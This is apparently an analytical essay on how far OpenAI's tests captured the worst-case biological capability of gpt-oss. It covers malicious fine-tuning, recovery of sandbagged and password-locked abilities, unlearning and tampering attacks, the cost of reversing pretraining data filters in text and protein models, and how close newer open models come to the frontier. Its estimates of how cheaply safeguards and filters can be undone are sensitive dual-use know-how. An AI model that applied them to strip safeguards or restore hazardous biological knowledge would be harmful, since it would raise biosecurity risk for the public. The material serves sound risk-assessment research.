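gpt-oss could already solve some debugging questions, so this cannot have blocked its training altogether. It might have done so on the hardest ones, where the experts' advantage may lie. Worked solutions written by experienced biologists could get around the problem, but Wallace and colleagues report trying supervised fine-tuning only for cybersecurity.

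Greenblatt and colleagues studied abilities that a suitable prompt could in principle reveal. They excluded gains from tools, scaffolds and very large training runs that teach new skills. They also warn that an ability hidden on purpose may be easier to find than one the model has never shown. Success on password-locked models is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can undo suppression, but much weaker evidence that it can reach a model's full potential.

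### Fine-tuning against clever prompts

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a later experiment that was closer to biology, reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started with a small Llama 3 model that answered 70% of a set of biology questions correctly. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge after training, producing 65 altered models. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering with the models' internals, including fine-tuning.

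The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompting attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see, on 60 models. One of the more successful unlearning methods had cut the biology score to 24%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt raised it to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%.

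This supports OpenAI's decision to retrain gpt-oss instead of relying on jailbreaks. But for Llama 3 without any unlearning, the best prompt raised the score from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. Nothing had been suppressed in that model, so a brief fine-tuning run had little to recover. gpt-oss never refused the ProtocolQA questions, so in debugging protocols it may have been more like this unaltered model than like the unlearned ones.

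One unlearning method resisted nearly all the fine-tuning attacks, but the models it produced had trouble writing fluently. OpenAI checked for this kind of damage when it removed refusals from gpt-oss.

Che and colleagues argue that testing a model with prompts gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, and that fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate of what unforeseen prompts could do. This is a useful upper estimate for a hosted model, whose users can only send prompts. But an attacker who has an open model's weights can also fine-tune it, probably for longer than the researchers did, so the researchers' figures are still lower bounds for open models. The researchers also studied only one family of small models.

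More recent work makes fine-tuning look less dependable. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests a method that changes a model's internal activity. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability.

The method in *Reference-Grafting* worked as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. On weights that an earlier group had released, though, it recovered between 44% of the hidden ability, in a Gemma model, and 99%, in a Mistral model.

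Fine-tuning did badly in some experiments in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). On a password-locked Mistral model, two forms of fine-tuning averaged 39% and 28% accuracy, with large differences between trials, while putting five worked examples in the prompt reached 58%. When the researchers hid the ability in another way, fine-tuning reached 55% to 58% and the five examples only 27%. A developer who wants to find the ceiling should therefore try several unrelated methods and keep the best score.

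Shared tools could make that easier. *TamperBench* (2026) brings many attacks and defences together in one toolkit and measures general ability as well as harmful compliance after tampering. Outsiders can repeat these tests, unlike OpenAI's. But a toolkit for breaking safeguards is not designed to make a model as good as possible at biology.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three parties to review its method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from them and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency. METR made 17 of the 22, and the table gives METR's own count of what OpenAI did with them.

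| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | High-urgency | High-urgency and implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

METR considers the sixth high-urgency item, on the criteria for a High rating, partly addressed.

The counts do not quite agree. METR understood the model card to claim nine of its recommendations, one more than its table shows. If METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, the other reviewers made only five, too few to account for the remaining six urgent ones. Perhaps some recommendations overlapped, or OpenAI divided them up differently.

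"Implemented" can also describe a limited response to a request. METR asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about attackers with few resources, and accepted a description of an attacker with a seven-figure budget. It also accepted the single plot for biology.

OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations: to use best-of-N on every test, to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, and to measure how far an open model could fill in for closed models when they refuse. On the third, OpenAI replied that closed models already answered its harmless biology questions, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks. These recommendations probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR regards all six of its own urgent items as at least partly addressed.

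In the review, OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

Fourteen business days is enough time to add a dataset or correct a test, but hardly enough to commission hundreds of debugging exercises from biologists, run another stage of pre-training or organise a trial with novices. The last three are among the changes most likely to alter the estimate. The reviewers could therefore improve OpenAI's planned experiment but had little scope to ask for a different one.

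Wallace and colleagues later presented the study at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Peer reviewers can assess a paper's reasoning, but they cannot verify scores that depend on unreleased weights and data.

### Protocol debugging and the unpublished thresholds

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If a model had to beat the experts on all four to reach the High threshold, o3 fell short only because of its ProtocolQA score.

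The true ceiling therefore matters most in debugging. The TroubleshootingBench results are somewhat reassuring, because o3 and gpt-oss also scored below the expert threshold there. But the training examples for debugging were artificial, and OpenAI reported no experiment with repeated answers for debugging tasks.

Outsiders do not know whether High requires success on every test, because OpenAI has not published its pre-registered thresholds. Pre-registration is meant to stop a developer from choosing the standard after seeing the result. On the tacit knowledge test, for instance, gpt-oss passes if the standard is the 80th-percentile expert but fails if it is the experts' consensus.

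METR's draft discussed how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria, and mentioned differences between an early version of OpenAI's paper and the published one. OpenAI asked METR to remove the passage about these differences because the company treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR removed it and says the edit did not change its conclusions.

It is reasonable to leave some room for judgement, because a score on 52 questions is too imprecise to decide a release by itself and a test may turn out to have a flaw. METR also notes that fixed thresholds are awkward when a developer adds new tests, as OpenAI did with TroubleshootingBench. It suggests sharing any updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that use them. A company that considered the thresholds sensitive could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document containing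 them in advance, and later let a reviewer confirm that nobody had altered it. OpenAI has promised pre-registration, but its promise doesn't include either of these safeguards.

### Could the test overstate the danger?

A test can underestimate a model's ceiling and still exaggerate the danger, because a high score may not mean much practical help. OpenAI's training material overlapped with its tests, and novices in the laboratory trial gained little measurable benefit from leading models. This would justify a higher danger threshold, but it is no reason to think that OpenAI found the highest score gpt-oss could reach.

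### Attackers outside the test

METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result. OpenAI's threat model does not cover this case because the start-up might have more resources than the assumed attacker. It might also have working biologists, private laboratory records and a commercial reason to pay for a long training run, all of which OpenAI's experiment lacked.

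Publishing the improved weights would raise the ceiling for everyone who came later. Let a₁(M) be the company's version of model M. Once its weights were public, an attacker with budget B could reach C*(a₁(M), B) without repeating the company's work. OpenAI's test concerns C*(M, B), the best the same attacker could do starting from the original weights.

Spending can also add up across groups. If five groups each spend $2 million improving the model and publish their results, the last version reflects $10 million of work, though none of them exceeded the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed. Some of their work might overlap, so they might achieve less than a single well-planned project with the same total budget. But a test of one attacker working alone from the original weights cannot rule out that several groups could achieve more together.

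## Whether further training restores filtered biological knowledge

A well-resourced group could also try to improve gpt-oss by training it on biological text that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. OpenAI's experiment did not include this. If filtering lowered the model's scores and an attacker could easily reverse the effect, the ceiling would be higher than OpenAI's results suggest.

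How far data filtering lowers the ceiling depends on what it costs to undo. Let M_f be the filtered model and M_u the same model as it would have been without filtering. Let R be the cost of turning M_f into at least as good a starting point as M_u, including the cost of finding suitable data. An attacker whose budget B exceeds R can pay for this and spend the rest as before, so

C*(M_f, B) ≥ C*(M_u, B − R).

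An attacker with $1 million keeps nearly the whole budget if R is $100, so filtering hardly changes the ceiling, but has only $100,000 left for everything else if R is $900,000. Nobody has published an estimate of R for gpt-oss, so the evidence comes from a rough comparison by OpenAI and from experiments on smaller models.

### The comparison with o4-mini

OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the gpt-oss data with filters from its earlier GPT-4o model, and it also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of this cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which does about as well on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology because OpenAI had not made the same cut to its data. After they gave both models the same anti-refusal training, the two had similar biology scores.

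This is fair evidence that the halving changed little, and repetition in the data may explain why. Suppose OpenAI dropped half of the documents at random. A fact that appears in k documents then remains in the data with probability

1 − (1/2)ᵏ.

The chance that a fact survives filtering is 50% if it appears in one document and 97% if it appears in five. Each remaining fact would appear less often in the training data, but only obscure facts would be missing entirely.

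Strict removal is different because it takes out nearly every document on a subject, leaving few repetitions. The o4-mini comparison provides little evidence about its effect. Wallace and colleagues name only the halving as a difference between the two models' data. If OpenAI also applied similar hazard filters to o4-mini, both models lacked the same material, and their equal scores cannot show how much that material would have helped.

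The two models may also differ in size, design and other training data. o4-mini might have been weaker at biology for an unrelated reason, which would have hidden any loss the halving caused in gpt-oss. A controlled experiment would train the same model twice, once with the filter and once without.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not get "quick wins" from giving gpt-oss more pre-training on biology. That is plausible for the kind of text that OpenAI halved, since o4-mini had more of it and did no better. But an attacker would probably be more interested in the documents that the hazard filters removed, and Wallace and colleagues say elsewhere that restoring those could bring further gains. If halving the data barely reduced gpt-oss's performance, as the comparison with o4-mini suggests, restoring the missing half would help an attacker little, but removing it also gave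 little protection.

### Strict filtering in text models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the controlled experiment at a smaller scale. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and varied how the data was filtered. The strict filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9% in a final stage that used higher-quality text. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Even with this review throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

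The word list caught about 98% of the documents on the target subjects. If its misses were independent, a fact that appeared in five documents would remain in the data with probability

1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096,

or about 10%, compared with 97% after random halving. The filter achieved this by being indiscriminate. In one of the two test collections, more than half of the documents it flagged were not about the target subjects.

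O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP questions that OpenAI used in its malicious fine-tuning. A model that always chose the longest of the four options would score 46% on the test, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In another format, where the model never saw the options side by side, filtering lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the same as guessing.

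On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered model kept a good part of its advantage over guessing:

(35.4 − 25)/(43.0 − 25) = 0.58.

It kept none in the other format. Some of the remaining 58% may come from skill at eliminating wrong options, but the filter may also have missed some biology that is easier to use on multiple-choice questions.

Filtering had little effect on other abilities. The average on four general benchmarks fell from 56.1% to 55.5% with the strict filter and rose slightly with the milder ones. Researchers at Anthropic got a broadly similar result when they filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this removed a third of their model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities while preserving useful capabilities.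 On a four-option test, that would be a fall from, say, 55% to 45%.

### How long the filtered models held out

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific text about the target subjects. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of text. Attackers can usually reverse safeguards added after pre-training, including the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested, within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Training on unrelated, harmless text did not restore their biological knowledge at all, though it quickly undid the competing safeguards. Someone who adapts a filtered model for ordinary office work is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

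In a University of Oxford press release (2025), Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is much stronger than those in the paper, where O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

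A later calculation supports the paper's caution. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the 10,000 steps as roughly the training needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single data-centre chip. At $5 an hour, that is

10 × $5 = $50.

Even a hundred times as much would be only $5,000, which the attacker in OpenAI's test could easily afford. So retraining the filtered models was still cheap, though much harder than retraining models with other safeguards.

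The $50 does not include the cost of data, which may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of documents from earlier researchers, who had spent more than $200,000 making it, its companions on other subjects and the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time, and that truly hazardous material would be harder to put together than the harmless substitute they used. These demands could stop a hobbyist, but probably not OpenAI's simulated attacker.

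It is also uncertain how well these results apply to a model like gpt-oss. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were much smaller, had no training as chat assistants, and scored only around 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test before filtering. A stronger model might learn new facts from fewer examples, but it might also have lost more knowledge to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues note that better attacks than theirs probably exist, so their results could overstate the models' resistance.

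### When the information is in the prompt

An attacker may be able to let the model read the missing knowledge when needed instead of training it back into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well in the "open-book" version, where the prompt included the abstract containing the answer, because they could still read and reason about a subject that was largely missing from their training.

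Circuit breaking alters a trained model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing. This safeguard did stop the models from using the supplied abstract. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstract, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

This matters for gpt-oss because OpenAI tested its biology model with a browser, which can supply many of the facts that filtering removes. The browser could also make it hard to tell from the scores how much filtering weakened the model. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find a passage, a person could find and read it directly, so the model may add little. The model would help more when the answer depends on combining many sources or on background knowledge the user doesn't know to look for.

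### A genome model without most viruses

Filtering has a different role in biological foundation models, which learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences rather than mainly from text. A novice could not learn laboratory technique from these models, but someone with expertise could use them to help design or alter a pathogen. Few have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that 95% of frontier language models have some safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other notable biological AI models.

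One exception is Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. In October 2025, Wei, Che and colleagues at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere reported on how robust this filtering was. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* introduced a framework called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

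Their framework has three measures. The simplest is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next letter of a sequence:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next letter. A model that gives all four DNA letters equal probability has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. For the other two measures, the researchers compared the model's predictions with laboratory data on how mutations change viral proteins and on how dangerous different influenza strains are to mice.

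Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some viruses and tested it on others. After less than one chip-hour of training, the model predicted sequences from a species closely related to those in the training data as well as it predicted harmless sequences. It had much more difficulty with more distant relatives. In one viral family, perplexity on the held-out group fell by about 20% but stayed higher than on harmless sequences. In another, longer training brought no significant improvement. Wei and colleagues therefore write in the abstract that excluded knowledge can be recovered rapidly "in some cases".

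On mutations, the researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the same order as the laboratory data and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. About 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning raised it from 0.034 to 0.164. That brought Evo 2 close to ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But 0.164 is still a weak correlation. Squaring it gives

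0.164² = 0.027,

so the model's ranking accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the laboratory ranking. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that the correlations are modest and that their findings do not show a real-world threat.

There were also signs that the filter had left some useful information in Evo 2. A simple statistical analysis of the model's internal activity, using a small number of laboratory results, reached a correlation of 0.159 without any fine-tuning. This was 53% higher than the roughly 0.10 reached by the same analysis of Llama, an ordinary text model. Because Llama was not trained on DNA sequences, only the difference is evidence that Evo 2 had learned something relevant from other organisms.

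The study had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. ESM-2 is a different kind of model with different training, so matching its score does not show that fine-tuning fully reversed the filter's effect.

### Protein models trained with and without viruses

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere reported an experiment that fills this gap. They trained models from scratch, using the ESM-2 design at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on nearly 50 million protein sequences and others on the same collection with viral proteins removed. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

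In the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation with laboratory data on viral mutations by 0.124 but left results for non-viral proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model gained 99% as much as the unfiltered one.

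The losses were uneven across viral families, however. Among families with enough test sequences, one accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences. Mutation scores for some other families barely fell. Broader filters also had diminishing returns. In the second-largest model, removing 42 times as many sequences increased the loss on viral proteins by a factor of only 1.6.

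Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the missing viral sequences until they matched their unfiltered counterparts. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 chip-hours, or $47–79 at $4 per chip-hour. Recovery on the mutation task cost even less. Average performance recovered fully, though performance on a few viral datasets stayed below the unfiltered model's.

The cost rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Their own figures suggest that the models would have to be very large indeed. Suppose the cost grew with the square of the number of parameters, which is faster than it grew between their two largest models. A model ten times the size of the largest would then cost up to

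$79 × 10² = $7,900.

This extrapolation is rough because each model had only one training run, which stopped earlier than the original ESM-2 developers' training did. The experiments also measured how well the models predict viral proteins, and there is no accepted way to convert that skill into a level of danger.

The researchers also found that filtering out some viral families reduced performance mainly on those families. Wei and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on one group of viruses helped little with distant relatives. If models need data on a particular family to become good at it, restricting access to the most sensitive data could work better than filtering alone, because an attacker would lack the data to restore the knowledge.

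### Why text and sequence models may differ

*Deep Ignorance* and the protein study both point to computing costs of less than $100, although the first seems to show that filtering lasts and the second that it doesn't. The two studies used different comparisons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards that fail almost at once, while in the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues compared the cost of recovery with what an attacker could afford.

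The bigger difference is in the data. Most of the relevant viral sequences are in public databases, labelled by species and ready for training. Textual knowledge is scattered among papers, manuals and discussions, and someone has to judge which of it is correct and useful. R may therefore consist almost entirely of computing costs for a sequence model, but mainly of expert labour costs for a text model.

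Filtered knowledge may also be easier to restore in sequence models because proteins from all forms of life obey the same physical rules. A filtered protein model has already learned those rules from millions of other proteins, so it has to learn only how viral proteins differ. Some biological facts in text, such as which of two reagents works, cannot be deduced from general principles, so a text model has to read them. The tests add to the difference because fine-tuning a protein model on viral sequences trains it on almost exactly what the test measures, whereas a text model trained on papers must then use what it has read to answer questions.

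gpt-oss is a text model, so *Deep Ignorance* is the closer guide, and OpenAI's simulated attacker could probably afford to reverse a filter like the one in that study. It is less clear how much this would raise the scores that mattered. gpt-oss already beat individual experts on the written tests of hazardous knowledge and fell short mainly in debugging laboratory protocols. Hazard filters presumably removed few ordinary protocols, and much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge that rarely appears in text. Restoring the filtered documents might therefore improve the model most where it was already strong.

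OpenAI could check this more easily than anyone else, because outsiders do not know which documents it removed. It could continue pre-training gpt-oss on those documents, repeat the malicious fine-tuning and compare the debugging scores with the earlier ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a few hundred million tokens would be a reasonable start, which is a tiny fraction of the trillions in the original run.

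## How close newer open models come to the biological frontier

Since OpenAI tested gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, other developers have published much stronger open models. These have probably caught up with the first closed systems that OpenAI treated as High in biology. But the evidence is less direct than the evidence on gpt-oss, because it comes largely from tests of general ability and from models that nobody had trained to be better at biology.

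### What developers have tested since gpt-oss

Researchers now widely accept the idea behind OpenAI's experiment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

Developers' evaluation practice seems to have changed less. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND paper by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), proposed evaluation approaches that account for the particular risks of open weights. It then reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

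The review covers evaluation in general, so it does not report how many developers adversarially fine-tuned a model in biology. Some may have run such tests without publishing them. Still, a developer whose evaluations used none of the four approaches is unlikely to have published anything as demanding as OpenAI's study.

Several of the strongest open models appeared after the review ended. One is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, thought it was probably the most capable open model at the time. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai published a coding comparison with Anthropic's Claude models but no benchmark results on GLM-5.2's safeguards.

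Z.ai was more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3. In August 2026, it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's stated reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, not its knowledge of biology. The delay was also shorter than the 14 business days OpenAI allowed for acting on its reviewers' recommendations.

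US government testing does not fill the gap. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that little was known about the administration's voluntary safety reviews, but that they apparently excluded open models. CAISI did assess GLM-5.2, but its report is dated 8 July, three weeks after the weights became publicly available.

Outside researchers have continued to fine-tune biological foundation models for capability, including Evo 2 and the protein models that the UK AI Security Institute helped to train. But these experiments assume a different attacker from the novices in OpenAI's definition of High. Wei and colleagues considered someone who wants to design a virus and can judge the model's output. The results therefore cannot replace a similar test on a newer chat model.

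### Tests of newer language models

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between fine-tuning an open model to perform better at harmful tasks and undoing its safety training. OpenAI did both to gpt-oss. Most outside tests of newer language models only undid the safety training or did neither, so they are closer to the safety-removal half of OpenAI's experiment than to the whole.

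In an interview that RAND published in October 2026, Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said that her team had evaluated a few open models and found their capabilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models". She said the team had also removed the models' safeguards, which was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She did not mention any training to make the models better at biology.

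The finding about safeguards agrees with the Llama 2 exercise of 2023. The finding about capability would matter more, but Guerra named no models and gave no scores in the interview. "Quite comparable" could mean a tie or a gap of several points, and a few points on a test such as ProtocolQA can determine whether a model beats the median expert. Guerra also cautioned that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, and that the risk of the whole process is very hard to test.

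SaferAI, a non-profit, also found that GLM-5.2 was close to the frontier, trailing two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by no more than a few months on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which drew on a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. SaferAI appears to have used the model as released. Anti-refusal training could hardly have raised its score, since there were no refusals to remove, but training in biology might have.

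CAISI also tested the model unaltered and did see some refusals. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI and SaferAI may have got different results because they used different requests. In CAISI's cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions but none of the ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit. A model trained to react to alarming language could easily behave the same way in biology.

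*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models design harmful mutations on a computer, provides some support for this explanation. On average, the models refused tasks that named a virus in about 24 of 45 cases (53%). They refused two comparably destructive tasks that didn't name one in only 8 (18%) and 6 (13%) of 45 cases.

A more serious limitation of CAISI's biology test is that it measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A model that confidently gave detailed wrong answers would score well, and answers of that kind misled novices in the laboratory trial. The test therefore provides evidence about GLM-5.2's willingness to help, but almost none about its biological skill.

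CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse because it used only prompts and did not remove the model's refusals. The jailbreaks also often made the answers less detailed. Anti-refusal training avoids that problem if it leaves the model's general ability intact, as OpenAI found it did with gpt-oss.

Test scores can be sensitive to elicitation. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt, supplied by Z.ai, that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. A tester who simply downloads a model and asks it questions could therefore easily underestimate it.

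### An open model ahead of a closed one

*DRYLAB-Bench* also measured capability. Without tools, the open model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest risk score, 0.52. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 scored 0.378. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 Max and the two DeepSeek models refused none of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, another closed model, refused 87 of 90.

Tools changed some models' scores by more than the 0.14 lead. They added 0.47 to Claude Fable 5's score but only 0.004 to Opus 5's. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.21 in one setting and lost 0.196 in another, where it relied too heavily on uninformative results. The model that scores best without tools may therefore not have the highest ceiling. Refusals could also have lowered some closed models' scores, as they did for the released gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response.

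The result does show that an open model can rank differently in biology than it does overall. Moonshot itself says Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, yet it beat at least one recent Anthropic model on this task. Designing mutations is expert work, however, and a model could be good at it without being able to help a novice rescue a failed cell culture.

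### The closed frontier at the end of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of the model with different safeguards. One variant, the counterpart of a helpful-only gpt-oss, had neither trained refusals in biology nor the separate classifiers that block biological requests. SecureBio does not describe any fine-tuning to increase the model's biological skill, so the reported scores are not estimates of a ceiling either.

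A variant with the classifiers switched off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), compared with 21.6% for human experts. It did equally well on an updated version of the test that makes shortcuts harder. These scores were about three points above GPT-6 Astra's. The new model improved a little on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but did worse on basic laboratory methods and on World-Class Biology. SecureBio found no clear jump in biological capability.

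SecureBio excludes refused questions from these scores. If a test has n questions and a model refuses r of them and answers c correctly, its corrected score is

c/(n − r).

A model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the others right has an ordinary score of 36% and a corrected one of 36/60 = 60%. The corrected score better estimates what an attacker could get after removing the refusals, but it overstates the model's ability if the questions it refuses are also the hardest for it. This overstatement is probably small for GPT-6.2 Astra, because four variants with different safeguards all scored between about 59% and 62%.

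Closed models seem to have improved only slowly on this test in 2026. In May, Hindustan Times had reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models. Slow progress at the frontier makes it easier for open models to catch up, and it also makes a lag measured in months hard to interpret. Roughly,

lag = gap in score ÷ closed models' rate of improvement.

An open model that trails closed models by 6 points is six months behind if closed models gain 12 points a year, but three years behind if they gain only 2. A developer could not tell from either time lag whether the open model had become dangerous.

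The best closed models may still be improving on tasks that question sets do not cover. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to reproduce published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. Across the tasks, the variant without safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, exceeding it in some cases. OpenAI's biology evaluation of gpt-oss included no task of this kind. A newer open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra in virology and still be well behind it on long technical projects.

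SecureBio's work also led OpenAI to change the model before release. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, although earlier checkpoints had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. OpenAI can keep such a fix in place because customers never receive the weights. Z.ai or Moonshot could make the same change to an open model before release, but anyone could then remove it with further training.

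### Have open models reached the level of July 2025?

OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. If open models trail closed ones by L months, they should reach a similar level L months after that date. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* makes a more general version of this inference and suggests that open models could soon cross critical capability thresholds.

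Newer estimates put the lag of open models behind closed ones at the low end of the 6-to-12-month range, or below it. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, cites an Epoch AI estimate of four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it, and in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it.

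The table adds each delay to July 2025.

| Estimate | What it measured | Delay | When open models would reach the July 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited in *BioTIER* | General capability | 4 months | November 2025 |
| CAISI | General capability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months | January 2026 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity skill of GLM-5.2 | 4 months | November 2025 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, recent models | 4–7 months | November 2025 to February 2026 |
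| AISI | Cybersecurity, most of 2025 | 6–10 months | January to May 2026 |
| *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* | General capability | 6–12 months | January to July 2026 |

All of these dates have passed. But none of the estimates comes from biology, so the inference holds only if open models are not much further behind in biology than in other fields.

CAISI's comparison makes it possible to work out how much further behind they could be. Let T be the release date of the closed model that an open model matches overall, and let d be the additional delay in biology. The open model has reached the July 2025 level in biology if

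T − d is no earlier than July 2025.

For GLM-5.2, T is December 2025, so the condition holds if d is at most about five months. GLM-5.2 could therefore be eleven months behind the frontier in biology, nearly twice its general delay, and still match a system from July 2025.

In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a close relative of GPT-5.2, OpenAI writes that it is treating the model as High in biology, "like other recent models". An open model that really matched GPT-5.2 in biology would therefore be at a level where OpenAI requires safeguards that no developer can enforce on public weights.

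### Why biology might lag behind the average

CAISI's overall rating combines 15 benchmarks: four on cybersecurity, three on software, three on mathematics, and five on science and general knowledge. Some of the science questions concern biology, but none of the benchmarks tests whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed.

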